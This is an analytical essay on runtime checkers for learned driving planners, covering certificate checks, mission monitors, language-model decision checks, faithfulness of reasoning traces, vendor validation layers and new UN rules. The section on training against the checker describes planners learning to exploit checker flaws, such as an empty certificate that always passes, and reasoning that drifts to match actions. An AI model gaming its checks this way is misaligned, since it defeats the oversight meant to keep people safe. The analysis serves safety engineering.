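The power cut shows that stopping can be safe for each car and still endanger people elsewhere. A proof that a stationary car will not cause a collision does not cover a patient in an ambulance behind it. The outage also shows that remote help cannot be the fallback when most of a fleet requests it at once. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, told Cyprus Mail that regulators should require backup remote operations for such emergencies. But more staff might not have been enough. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so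 particular cars might have had to move first, which is difficult to organise if the system treats every car as independent.

The requests for confirmation during the outage may still have been necessary, because a signal can look dark either when the power is off or when the camera fails to detect a lit lamp. Waymo has since begun giving its cars information about regional outages, so that they can cross "more decisively". This gives the cars more evidence, which is better than accepting weaker evidence everywhere.

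A certificate checker would need a similar provision. If it accepted only a green light as permission to cross, it would refuse every crossing at a junction where the signal was out. Designers would have to define a separate certificate for crossing after a full stop, with evidence that the signal is off and that conflicting traffic has stopped or is far enough away.

### Safe but going nowhere

A parked car can satisfy every safety proof described so far. The proofs guarantee that the car always has a safe fallback, but not that the checker will ever accept another action, so progress is a separate requirement. For example, a car that stops behind a broken-down lorry may be stuck if the checker accepts only trajectories within the lane.

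Waiting can also use up a resource the car needs later, such as battery charge. In *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, Trock (2026) reports that idling Waymo cars ran out of battery in holiday traffic and blocked the road for hours. Each moment of waiting may have been safe, but eventually the cars could not move out of the way.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) describes a monitor that checks each command from the planner against the car's mission. The mission consists of the checkpoints the car must visit, its goal, the areas it must avoid and its remaining fuel budget. The monitor predicts the next several steps and rejects the command if those steps include a safety violation or make the mission impossible to complete. For example, the monitor rejects a command to skip a required checkpoint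 even if the road is clear.

They tested the monitor in a simple motorway simulator with a planner that gave faulty commands. Each method had 108 runs:

| Monitor | Share of missions completed | Average fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0 |
| Checks whether the mission is in trouble now | 0.44 | 30.3 |
| Predicts safety only | 0.48 | 2.8 |
| Simplex-style safety monitor | 0.44 | 1.4 |
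| Predicts safety and mission | 0.73 | 5.4 |

The monitor that looked only at the current state intervened most often in this comparison, but it did not increase the number of completed missions compared with having no monitor. Tsai and Hariri explain that it often reacted when the mission was already in serious trouble.

The safety-only monitors detected none of the mission faults, which was inevitable because they had no information about checkpoints, restricted areas or fuel. The rise in the mission success rate from 0.44 to 0.73 is more informative, but roughly a quarter of the missions still failed, and the injected faults were exactly the kinds that the new monitor checks for.

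The method checks only the planner's command. When it rejects one, the car slows down and keeps to its lane, but the published algorithm does not test whether the car can still complete its mission after this fallback. In a traffic jam with a low battery, slowing down might strand the car. The checker could run the same prediction on the available fallbacks, to prefer stopping in a lay-by over stopping at a junction, or driving to a nearby charger over a long wait.

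A mission check also makes the monitor less tolerant, because it rejects some safe actions. It is best kept separate from the safety check, so that the monitor never approves an unsafe action, even if the planner shows that every safe one would leave the passengers stranded.

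## What a learned planner can offer as evidence

Certified control assumes that a logical argument can justify the planner's design, and Jackson and colleagues call this assumption an essential limitation. They give end-to-end learning, where a single neural network connects the sensors to the actuators, as an example of a design that violates it. Nobody can write down why such a network works, and it may behave unpredictably in scenes its training data did not cover.

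But the same paper allows the planner to use learned software, and the LiDAR check does not use any information about the planner's design. If the check is sound, an action that passes it is safe even if the planner chose it for a bad reason. So whether the planner's opacity matters depends on what the certificate has to show.

### When the planner's reasons don't matter

Suppose a network proposes continuing at 20 m/s without any supporting evidence. A separate program, which doesn't need to be trusted either, can search the current scan for distant points whose lines of sight cross the lane close enough together, and attach them to the proposal as a certificate. If the certificate passes the check, the space ahead was clear of large obstacles, even if the network's proposal had nothing to do with the road. In an unfamiliar scene, the network might propose driving at a wall, but the scan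 would contain no points to support that proposal.

This also works for a network that outputs only steering and throttle. The program can calculate where the command would take the car in the next tenth of a second and append a braking manoeuvre. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) reports that developers often limit learned software to higher-level choices, such as which manoeuvre to make, and use conventional methods underneath as a safeguard.

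Jackson and colleagues argue that a designer with a sound scheme for judging obstacles could presumably turn the argument for it into a certificate, and that if this is impossible, the scheme itself is doubtful. This reply fails when the evidence for a claim exists only inside the network. Suppose a network has learned to drive over empty paper bags and is right 999 times out of 1,000. LiDAR points cannot show that a particular bag is empty, so the only argument for driving over it is the network's past record, which is weak evidence about an object unlike those in the record. The designer can either add the network to the trusted base for this claim or accept that the car stops for bags.

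For collision geometry, the main drawback of an opaque planner is that the checker refuses more actions. For claims about what an object is or what a signal permits, the designer has to either accept refusals or trust the network. The table lists what a planner might send and how much a checker could verify on its own.

| Evidence | What a checker can test without trusting the network | What remains open |
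|---|---|---|
| Intended and fail-safe trajectories | Whether they avoid every listed road user, under stated limits on motion | Whether the list is complete |
| Detected objects | Whether sensor readings support each reported position | Missing objects, and most categories |
| Proof about the car's response | Whether the car stays near a fixed plan under bounded disturbances | Whether the plan suits the present scene |
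| Reasoning trace | Whether the trajectory carries out the stated manoeuvre, if the manoeuvre is precise enough | Whether the reasons are true, and whether they influenced the trajectory |

### Decisions from a language model

*SanDRA* describes a safety check that does not use the planner's reasoning. Its software turns the detected vehicles, the map, the weather and the traffic rules into a text description. A language model reasons about this text step by step and returns a ranked list of actions, each pairing a speed choice with a lane choice, such as stopping while staying in the lane.

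The software translates each pair into a formula about how the car's state may change over the next few seconds. A decision to move left might become "at some point, the car is in the left lane". The software then adds formulas for the traffic rules and computes which states the car could reach while satisfying all the formulas and avoiding the predicted positions of other road users. If the car can reach no such state at any one time step, the software rejects the pair and tries the next one. If every pair fails, or the language model responds too late, the car follows a fail-safe trajectory.

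The ranking affects how well the car drives, but a bad ranking cannot make the check accept an impossible action. The team fine-tuned language models on recorded human driving. They put the driver's choice first in each training example and filled the remaining places with other feasible pairs at random. A model trained this way has little basis for ranking its second and third choices, so the car may drive oddly when the check rejects the first.

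*SanDRA* describes the accepted actions as provably safe, but the check as published is weaker than that. Computing the car's exact reachable set is usually infeasible, so the software computes a slightly larger one. For other road users, a larger set is cautious because it keeps the car away from places they might not reach. For the car itself, a larger set is optimistic. Suppose a lane change is safe only if the car has covered at least 30 metres after two seconds, and the car can cover at most 29.8. If the enlarged set extends to 30.2 metres, it is not empty, and the lane change passes although no safe trajectory exists. (The numbers are invented.)

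An empty set therefore proves that an action is impossible, but a non-empty set does not prove that it is safe. To prove safety, a trajectory planner can then find a specific trajectory inside the set and a checker can verify it. The design allows the first step, since it can pass the set to a trajectory planner as a constraint, but it also lets the controller carry out the accepted action directly.

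The guarantee also depends on the predictions of other traffic. The team ran simulations with set-based predictions, which cover everything other vehicles might do under the assumed limits, and with most-likely predictions, which cover only their expected movements. Only the set-based version can support a worst-case claim. In both versions, the description comes from a list of detected obstacles, so the language model gets no information about a cyclist who is missing from the list.

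### Detected objects

The term "end-to-end" now also covers driving networks that output more than commands. In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) find that many influential systems keep structured intermediate results, such as detected objects and maps of occupied space. UniAD, for example, combines object detection and tracking, road mapping, movement prediction and planning in one system organised around the final plan.

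A planner of this kind could send its list of detected objects with the trajectory. The checker could confirm that LiDAR points lie where the network reports a van, and that the trajectory avoids the van. If the network detects a cyclist but plans a path through her, the checker catches the contradiction. If the network misses her, the list and the trajectory will probably both be wrong in the same way. Simple plausibility tests help little with this error. Jackson and colleagues mention "reasonableness monitors", which reject nonsensical results such as a mailbox crossing the street, but these would accept a list that omits the cyclist.

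The list can instead come from another source, as in *AutoAgent0* (2026), which adds a run-time monitor to an existing learned planner without retraining it. A different neural network detects the objects, and fixed rules score each trajectory the planner proposes. If no proposal passes, a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, chooses from 15 prepared manoeuvres, such as reversing or passing an obstacle on the left. Ordinary code turns the choice into trajectories, which must also pass the rules. If none passes, the car brakes.

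The score of a trajectory is

C · R · P · (5T + 5E + 2K)/12

and it must be at least 0.43. The terms are:

- C is 0 if the trajectory leads to a predicted collision within a set time, and otherwise 1.
- R is 1 if the trajectory ends in a driving or parking lane, 0.5 if it ends on the shoulder, and 0 if it ends off the road.
- T is 0 if the car would come within about a second of a collision, and otherwise 1.
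- P is 0 if T is 0 because of a pedestrian, and otherwise 1.
- E is the car's progress along the route compared with driving at 5 m/s, from 0 to 1.
- K is 1 if the trajectory ends within 1.5 metres of a lane's centre, and otherwise 0.

The weighted sum lets progress compensate for danger. Take a trajectory that stays in its lane but narrowly misses another vehicle, so that T is 0 and the other terms except E are 1. It passes if 5E + 2 is at least 5.16, which means that E must be at least 0.63. The car therefore passes the score test if it averages about 3.2 m/s or more, and fails if it goes more slowly. The team noticed this problem for pedestrians and added P to prevent it, but left it in place for vehicles. (Other rules can still reject the trajectory, for instance when the route is blocked.)

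The predictions behind C and T assume that other vehicles keep their current steering and acceleration and that a person standing still stays put, so they don't cover a pedestrian who steps off the kerb. The list of objects also depends on learned software. In an optional step, a vision-language model reviews disagreements between the detector and the LiDAR and can delete an object from the list. Wrongly deleting an object removes a real obstacle from the check, so this model belongs to the trusted base too.

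The team tested the system on Fail2Drive, a set of routes with unusual situations in the CARLA simulator, adding one part at a time:

| Version | Successful routes (%) | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Learned planner alone | 63.4 | 0.445 |
| With the rules, braking if nothing passes | 60.0 | 0.095 |
| With a corrected list of objects | 74.0 | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres | 83.4 | 0.145 |
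| As above, with the simulator's true scene data | 90.3 | 0.110 |

The rules alone prevented almost four fifths of the collisions, which is strong evidence that checking a learned planner's output is useful even without a proof. But the recovery manoeuvres almost tripled collisions, from 0.050 to 0.145 per route, even though each manoeuvre had to pass the rules before it started. The team attributes this to the car moving past obstacles where it would otherwise have braked. Collisions also continued when the monitor had the true scene data, so a better list of objects would not by itself make the accepted trajectories safe.

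Braking, the last resort, does not have to pass the rules, and *AutoAgent0* states that it lacks the assurance of a checked trajectory. The version that relied on unchecked braking had the fewest collisions in these tests. This does not make the fallback safe in general, because the averages do not show how often the car braked with traffic close behind, where stopping can itself cause a crash.

The tests also paused the simulator while the vision-language model chose a manoeuvre. The model's median response time was 4.18 seconds, long enough for a car at 10 m/s to travel 42 metres. The team acknowledges that the results therefore do not show that a car would be protected during such a delay on a real road.

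### Proofs about networks

The most direct way to address the opacity of a planner's network would be to prove something about the network itself. Verification tools compute limits on a network's output that hold for every input in a given range, but these limits become looser as the network grows. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, report that for networks that control a moving machine, the tools are practical only up to a few hundred neurons. Generative planners, which produce varied trajectories much as image generators produce pictures, often have millions of neurons.

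Larger proofs would not necessarily help, because someone still has to decide what to prove. Suppose a tool could show that small changes to the camera image never move the planned trajectory by more than 10 centimetres. A network that ignores cyclists could meet this limit and still plan the wrong trajectory.

Nath and colleagues leave the large network unverified and check whether the vehicle can safely follow one fixed plan from that network. A second network, a tracking controller with at most 100 neurons, steers the vehicle along the plan. Its inputs at each step are the differences between the vehicle's current state and the next few points of the plan. Because this controller is small, verification tools can compute a region that contains every state the vehicle could reach, for all starting points in a chosen range and all disturbances up to a chosen size. If the region stays within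 the permitted area and ends at the goal, the plan is safe to follow.

A simplified example shows why the plan's origin no longer matters. Suppose the controller halves the vehicle's distance from the plan at every step, and wind or wheel slip adds at most 0.1 metres each time. A vehicle that starts within 0.4 metres of the plan is within 0.3 metres after one step, 0.25 after two and 0.225 after three, and it never strays more than 0.4 metres. If the plan keeps the vehicle's body at least half a metre from every wall, the vehicle will not hit one, whether a diffusion model or a person produced the plan.

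The team generates and verifies many plans in advance and stores those that pass. During operation, the vehicle uses the stored plans to imitate the original planner's choices wherever this is safe. The team tested the method on simulated ground robots and quadcopters and on a real wheeled robot. The proofs assume a known model of how the vehicle moves, a known limit on disturbances and a permitted area specified beforehand.

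Proofs of this kind could show that the car follows its trajectory to within a stated distance, which the reachability checks need as a premise. Engineers might verify a lane change at 20 m/s and store the strip of road that the car could occupy during it. A stored plan cannot account in advance for the traffic on a particular road, so the checker would then confirm that the strip is clear of the other road users' reachable sets. It would also confirm that the car's present state is within the verified starting range. The checker would need trustworthy measurements of the car's state, but would not have to repeat the proof or inspect the planner.

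Statistical methods can handle larger networks. They estimate a region that should contain the vehicle with, say, 99% probability. Nath and colleagues point out that a common version, conformal prediction, requires the test data to resemble, in a specific sense, the data used to set the limits, and that this requirement often fails when vehicles react to their surroundings. Such estimates are least reliable in unfamiliar scenes, where a learned planner is also least predictable.

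### Reasoning traces

Some recent planners produce text along with each trajectory, such as "slow down for the red traffic light ahead". This text looks like the explanation that, according to the opacity objection, learned planners lack. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) tested whether such reasoning traces could help a run-time monitor detect unsafe trajectories.

They ran Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from NVIDIA with 10 billion parameters, in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. They collected 150 pairs, each with a reasoning trace and a trajectory covering the next 6.4 seconds. Human annotators first judged the traces without using the trajectories. A trace counted as reliable if its claims about the scene were correct, the proposed manoeuvre was safe, and the claims supported the manoeuvre.

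Only 100 of the 150 traces met this standard. Of the other 50, 43 contained a false or unsupported claim about the scene. One, for example, described a vehicle in the next lane as directly ahead. Traces were reliable more often for routine driving, such as following another vehicle (40 of 52), than for lane changes (16 of 42), which are among the decisions where a checker most needs evidence.

For the 100 reliable traces, the annotators then judged whether the trajectory carried out the stated manoeuvre. It did so in 74 cases. They also judged whether each trajectory was safe:

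| Trace and trajectory | Pairs | Unsafe trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable trace, trajectory agrees | 74 | 2 |
| Reliable trace, trajectory disagrees | 26 | 7 |
| Unreliable trace | 50 | 8 |

Of the 26 trajectories that disagreed with their trace, 7 (27%) were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 (3%) that agreed. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but it is a poor reason to refuse an action, because the other 19 disagreeing trajectories were safe. Agreement is also weak evidence for accepting an action. With 2 unsafe cases in 74, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 9%. In a separate set of 15 unsafe trajectories from hazardous scenes, all with reliable traces, 5 agreed with their trace.

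One person made most of the human judgements behind these figures. A second annotator independently labelled 10 of the 150 pairs and agreed on reliability in 9 of them. The team chose the scenes for variety, so the percentages do not measure how often such errors occur in ordinary driving.

The comparison is difficult to automate because the text describes lanes and other vehicles, while the trajectory is a list of positions. In one case the trace described a slight move to the left, and the car did move left relative to its lane, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. But because the road curved right, the trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading.

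Yu and colleagues therefore gave the automatic judge, usually a language model, the car's position relative to the lane as well as the raw trajectory. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, this raised the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, from 0.61 to 0.82. The judge with lane positions found 21 of the 26 disagreements and raised 4 false alarms. It was much weaker at detecting unsafe trajectories, flagging 7 of the 9 unsafe ones but also 18 of the 91 safe ones.

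Alpamayo produces ten plans a second, and most of the judges were too slow to check each one. The fastest, a model that returns probabilities instead of writing text, took about 0.1 seconds but had an F1 score of only 0.65. The version that uses the car's position in the lane also needs a detailed map. No version can detect unreliable traces, which the annotators had already removed in the experiment.

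### Why agreement proves so little

A trace can be false and still agree with the trajectory. If the trace gives a vehicle ahead as the reason to slow down, but that vehicle is actually in the next lane, a trajectory that slows down still matches the trace and is harmless only by luck. In another of Yu and colleagues' examples, the trace contained a plan to move left and overtake although an oncoming car was in the opposing lane. A trajectory that followed this plan would match the trace and be dangerous.

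Agreement also does not show that the stated reason caused the action. The network might brake because the car in front has slowed, then produce a sentence about a visible red light. Both outputs come from the same images, so they can match without one influencing the other. To test for influence, an experimenter has to change the text but not the images. If the trajectory stays the same when "stop because the light is red" becomes "continue because the light is green", the text had no effect on it.

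*VLADriveBench*, a 2026 study by Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, made interventions of this kind. According to a summary by Yu and colleagues, the reasoning influenced the car's actions in Alpamayo 1.5 but not in ORION, another driving model. A different experiment disturbed the sensor inputs of an earlier Alpamayo model, and the trajectories deviated 5.3 times as much when the reasoning changed as when it didn't. This is weaker evidence of influence, because a severe disturbance could change the reasoning and the trajectory independently.

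Even proof that a trace influenced an action would not make the trace sufficient evidence for that action. If the car drove on because the planner falsely believed the light was green, the trace would be an accurate account of a mistake, and the checker would still need evidence about the light.

A trace can still be useful to a checker that treats its statements as unproven claims. As with the rule for school buses, the checker can refuse an action based only on a statement that calls for caution, but it needs independent evidence for a statement that would permit one.

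### Training against the checker

A planner that often proposes actions the checker refuses will make the car stop a lot, so engineers have good reason to train it on the checker's decisions. GeoDiff, an indoor robot planner built around its verifier's requirements, obtained far more certificates than a conventional planner, even though the conventional planner found routes for most of the tasks. Training could also help a learned planner get more actions certified, but it changes which errors reach the checker.

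Training that rewards speed and penalises refusals is likely to shrink safety margins, because it favours the fastest action that still passes the checker. Suppose the LiDAR points show 32.7 metres of clear road, and the checker assumes a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 7.5 m/s². The highest speed that passes is 20 m/s. If the brakes achieve only 7 m/s², a car at that speed needs 34.6 metres to stop and overshoots by almost 2 metres. A more cautious planner driving at 18 m/s would need 28.5 metres with the same brakes and would stop in time. A small error in the safety argument, here the assumed braking, becomes dangerous when the planner uses all the space the checker allows.

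Training could also lead the planner to find mistakes in the specification. For example, a certificate with no points and two suitable row heights passes the published LiDAR checks in every scene. Someone writing a planner by hand would have no reason to send one, but a network that learns to construct certificates and is rewarded whenever one passes might discover it. A correct proof covering every possible certificate would rule this out, since it makes no assumption about how the planner chooses certificates. Testing can't rule it out because the results describe only the proposals of the planner that engineers tested.

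The checker's measured error rate can become misleading even if the planner doesn't learn to exploit the checker's flaws. Suppose the old planner made 10,000 dangerous proposals, of which the checker refused 9,990. Training the planner on those refusals then eliminates 99% of the proposals the checker used to catch but none of those it missed, leaving about 100 that it catches and the same 10 that it misses. The checker now misses about 9% of dangerous proposals instead of 0.1%. The car is no less safe than before, but anyone who still relied on the old figure would greatly overestimate how reliably the checker catches the new planner's dangerous proposals.

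These effects follow from how optimisation works, but their size in a real car is conjecture. The recovery experiments in *AutoAgent0* offer some indirect evidence, because the system searches for manoeuvres that its rules accept. Collisions were higher when the software tried different settings for the manoeuvre chosen by the vision-language model and kept the highest-scoring trajectory (0.200 per route) than when it used standard settings (0.125). The share of successful routes barely differed (77.3% and 77.0%). One would expect this if the search found trajectories that scored well without being safer.

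Other results from the same experiment fit this pattern less well. Allowing up to three attempts brought the rate back to 0.125 collisions per route. Telling the model why the rules had rejected its earlier attempts gave 0.145, with 83.4% of routes successful. Over 200 routes, that is 25 collisions against 29, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model was also only searching during operation and had not been trained against the rules. A network trained over millions of attempts would have far more opportunity to find the rules' weaknesses.

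Yu and colleagues describe a study by Foutter and colleagues in which further training often improved Alpamayo models' trajectories while the models' reasoning stayed the same or got worse. Developers have begun to reward agreement between the reasoning and the trajectory. This reward can make the trajectory follow the reasoning, but it can equally make the reasoning describe whatever the network was going to do anyway. The agreement score rises in both cases, so it is weaker evidence about the reasoning once models are trained to raise it.

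Engineers could protect the margins by training the planner against stricter limits than the checker uses in the car. If the permitted gap were 0.6 metres in training and 0.9 on the road, a proposal at the edge of the training limit would still be 0.3 metres within the road limit. This would not help with the empty certificate, which passes under any gap limit. To catch flaws of that kind, engineers could check accepted actions with a slower, independent test that is not used in training, and repeat it whenever they retrain the planner.

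## How far checks in production vehicles amount to certificates

Several companies describe software that checks a learned planner's proposals while the car drives. Four questions show how close such a check comes to certified control:

- Does the planner send evidence with each proposed action?
- Does a separate component check the proposal, with the power to block it?
- Is the safety argument fixed at design time and open to inspection?
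- Is the checker small enough to verify?

A system can do badly on these questions and still be very safe. But outsiders then have to judge it by its driving record or the company's assurances, because they have no argument to examine.

### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a blog post from December 2025, describes a separate layer of onboard software that verifies the trajectories produced by a generative model. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, from August 2026, Waymo calls this layer "independent" and a "hard backstop". The layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws.

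The driving model may also send something like evidence. Its final stage predicts what other road users will do, maps the road, generates trajectories and outputs "signals for trajectory validation". Waymo says the model's explicit lists of objects and road features also help validate its output during driving. Waymo does not explain in either post what the signals contain or how the layer uses them, and the layer's independence from the model depends on both.

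If the signals identify laser returns from beyond the stopping distance, the layer could test them against the scan, as in certified control, and a wrong signal would at worst make the layer refuse a safe action. If the signals are a list of objects and the layer only tests whether the trajectory avoids them, the check will miss every object the model missed. If they are a confidence score, comparing it with a threshold only measures the model's own confidence. The layer might also do its own perception, which would make it more independent but add that perception software to the trusted base.

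Shared training can also lead the planner and the validation layer to make the same mistakes. Waymo's driving software, its simulator and its Critic (software that grades driving) all derive from one foundation model, but Waymo does not state whether the validation layer does too. If the planner and the layer both learned from a simulator that never shows a lorry with an overhanging load, both may misjudge one on the road.

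The August post calls the layer "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning and "reasoning inspired by Generative AI". If a large network produces the verdict, the layer cannot yet be formally verified, because the proof tools that Nath and colleagues reviewed handle only a few hundred neurons in a control loop. But the description also fits a design in which learned software predicts other road users' movements and a small fixed program compares the trajectory with the limits. Engineers could verify that program, although the predictions would still be part of the trusted base. "Hard" refers to the layer's authority to stop a trajectory, not to how often its verdicts are right.

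Neither post reports how often the layer rejects a trajectory or what the car does next. In December, Waymo claimed that its cars had less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers. If accurate, this is strong evidence that the whole vehicle is safer, but it does not show how much the layer contributes, because the planner may rarely propose anything dangerous. The cars that illegally passed stopped school buses in 2025 are a small piece of evidence against the layer. Either it did not check for that violation at the time, or the check failed.

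### NVIDIA's two stacks

NVIDIA, which supplies carmakers with computers and driving software, describes its DRIVE AV software as two stacks, or complete chains of driving software, in the same car. One is an end-to-end stack that runs Alpamayo, the model whose reasoning traces Yu and colleagues tested. The other is a "safety-certified perception and planning stack". NVIDIA's Ali Kani told Turing Post that this classical stack provides redundancy, verification and explicit guardrails. The software debuts in the Mercedes-Benz CLA at "Level 2++", where a human driver supervises and is the last fallback.

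A diagram in a product brief from NVIDIA (2025) indicates how the car chooses between the end-to-end model and the modular stack. The controls receive either a "Validated E2E Plan" or a "Fallback Plan", and other labels include "Anomalies and Uncertainty" and "Safety Guardrails". The guardrails seem to test the end-to-end plan, and the modular stack seems to supply the fallback. That would be a Simplex architecture that tests each proposal.

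The brief does not give the rule for accepting a plan. Suppose the end-to-end model plans to drive around a stationary van, and the modular stack plans to stop behind it. If the guardrails require the two plans to agree, the car stops, and the end-to-end model adds little in the unusual scenes NVIDIA included it to handle. If the guardrails only check the plan against the modular stack's list of objects, the car can pass the van, but that list becomes part of the trusted base. If they rely mainly on the model's uncertainty, they will miss cases where the model is confidently wrong.

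In June 2026, NVIDIA described the guardrails as "deterministic, rule-based functions" that include automatic emergency braking. A deterministic function always gives the same output for the same input, which makes it easier to test, but a wrong input still leads to a wrong output. The guardrail software also includes "world model perception", which NVIDIA does not define there. Some of the listed functions, such as lane departure warning, alert a driver, and NVIDIA does not explain how they would restrain a driverless car.

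NVIDIA has not stated the size of the guardrails, the part of its vehicle safety system, Halos, that accepts or rejects a plan. The 2025 brief gives only a total for Halos of seven million lines of safety-assessed code. The testing company TÜV SÜD certified NVIDIA's operating system for the most demanding safety level of ISO 26262, a standard for vehicle electronics. This certification supports confidence in the platform that a checker would run on, but it does not show that a trajectory is safe if the guardrails accept it.

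### NVIDIA's reasoning traces

NVIDIA uses reasoning traces mainly during development. In a guide to Alpamayo 2 Super, a 34-billion-parameter model, NVIDIA says that traces support its safety validation by showing developers how the model understood a scene. Developers can use them to find difficult recordings or to tell whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action. The model can also serve as a teacher for smaller models that run in the car. None of these uses involves testing a trace before the car acts.

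The model can also draw a box around each object that its answer mentions, which comes closer to evidence that a program could test. On NVIDIA's internal test set, the overlap between the predicted and correct boxes was 71% of the total area they covered. A box of the right size, shifted sideways by 17% of its width, would score the same. A checker could compare the boxes with LiDAR points, but the boxes, like any list of detected objects, would not show what the model had missed.

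The same model writes reasoning labels for recorded drives, which developers can use as training data. By default, its input includes the path the car took next. A reason chosen to fit a known action may be plausible but unrelated to why the driver acted. A planner trained on such labels could learn to produce convincing explanations that are poor evidence.

NVIDIA's main evidence for safety is statistical. *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, by Topan, Anand and colleagues, explains how to gather it from road tests, simulation and customers' cars. For example, to show with 95% confidence that a failure occurs at most once in 20,000 hours, developers need about 60,000 hours without one. Some of the software that grades simulated drives uses reachability calculations to determine which obstacles mattered. A run-time checker could use similar calculations, but this software does them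 after the drive has ended.

The framework's example targets would also limit a production checker to very few false refusals. One target allows a single false emergency braking at high speed per 10,000 hours. A monitor that checks ten times a second and brakes at each refusal could therefore make only one such error in 360 million checks.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety at Mobileye

Mobileye has the most open safety argument of the three companies, because it published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) and its proofs. According to Mobileye, RSS is the basis of its vehicles' driving policy, runs on its EyeQ chips and governs all of a vehicle's decisions through five rules. Slides by Jack Weast of Intel and Mobileye, hosted by the US standards institute NIST, show a "Doer-Checker" design in which an AI-based planner proposes an action and a checker tests whether it is safe. If it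 isn't, the car responds in a prescribed way, such as braking to restore a safe distance.

These two descriptions leave it unclear how separate the check is from the planner. If the code that chooses actions also contains the rules, a mistake in the right-of-way rule could affect both the proposed action and the check on it. The slides show the checker as a separate component. In either case, RSS needs no evidence from the planner and leaves the perception system in the trusted base.

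A production car also needs values that the proofs leave open, such as how hard the car in front can brake. Mobileye argues that these values must balance safety against usefulness. Its example is a residential street lined with parked cars, where a child on a fast electric bike could ride out at any moment. To stop within 2 metres, a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 7.5 m/s² could drive at only about 10 km/h. Mobileye points out that people do not drive that slowly and that society accepts some "reasonable risk". This is a fair defence of a less strict rule, but the safety argument then rests on accepting that risk, and outsiders need to know the values to assess it.

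Going by what the companies have disclosed, none of their checks is a certificate check in the full sense:

| System | Evidence from the planner | Separate check | Fixed, open argument | Small enough to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR prototype at MIT | Selected LiDAR points | Yes | Published, with some errors | 32 lines, with a handwritten proof |
| Waymo | Validation signals, contents undisclosed | Yes, according to Waymo | Undisclosed | Size undisclosed, at least partly learned |
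| NVIDIA | None described for the check in the car | Apparently, from the diagram | Rule for accepting a plan undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Mobileye | RSS needs none | Yes in the slides, unclear in the driving policy | Rules and proofs published | Short formulas, size of production code undisclosed |

### The dispute over end-to-end driving

In its August post, Waymo also attacked its competitors' designs. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said "pure end-to-end systems are not able to meet our safety bar" at Waymo's scale. He argued that even the best models hallucinate, and that a car cannot undo an action the way a user can reload a page. Waymo adds in the post that it is hard to understand how a network that turns pixels directly into steering commands reaches its decisions.

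Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of such networks but includes no reply from them. NVIDIA argues for the same approach in its safety report, saying that a single model avoids an overcomplicated chain of modules and can respond to real situations more holistically. Waymo's post supports part of this argument. The company dropped its many specialised models because they had become unmaintainable, and it now prefers to let data determine what is relevant instead of relying on "brittle human priors".

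That reasoning also applies to the lists of objects that pass between modules. A driver might slow down when a ball rolls out from between parked cars, because a child may follow. If the list has no category for balls, the planner never receives this clue, whereas a single network could learn to use it. But Waymo's model should keep much of this advantage, because its parts also exchange richer learned data and are trained together. NVIDIA recommends guardrails around generative models, so its case for end-to-end driving is compatible with Waymo's demand for a separate check.

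Neither Waymo's post nor the interview gives results for the end-to-end systems Waymo tried. Those systems may have failed for lack of a check, or because of their sensors or training data. All sides have money at stake. Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants would favour it because of its long head start, while newer rivals could reach the road sooner if a single model were enough. NVIDIA sells the computers that run both kinds of software, and a car with two stacks needs more computing power than a car with one.

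The LiDAR certificate works with either kind of planner. But according to Axios, Tesla relies on cameras alone, so its cars would need a different way to show that the space ahead is empty.

### What the rules require

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. One is a UN Regulation, under which national authorities approve vehicle types. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries such as the United States can incorporate into their own rules. The UN Regulation still had to pass a six-month waiting period. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object in that time, according to a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July.

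Both texts centre on a safety case for the whole driving system. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), manufacturers must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and an authority or designated assessor reviews their claims, arguments and evidence. Japan's representative says in a meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026) that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks.

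NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists the main provisions of the January draft, which cover driving performance, interaction with users, safety management, the manufacturer's testing, the safety case and monitoring after deployment. The list includes no run-time check or evidence for each action. A short list could omit a detailed clause, but a requirement for one particular design would fit poorly with the rest. The draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* allows different ways of showing that a system matches a careful driver, without presuming that any is better. A manufacturer could therefore use a certificate checker to support its safety case, or do without one. National rules may go further. China's representative said her country's regulation builds on the global draft but adds more detailed provisions.

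The texts also require vehicles to record safety-relevant data, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports. A log of certificates and refusals could form part of this record. But such a record helps investigators after an event and does not provide the check that a certificate has to pass before the car moves.

ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, such as a processor fault or a software bug. Topan and colleagues use it alongside UL 4600 and other standards to structure a safety case. Engineers may add run-time monitors to control faults they identify under ISO 26262, but a monitor can catch a failed processor without evidence that a particular lane change is safe.

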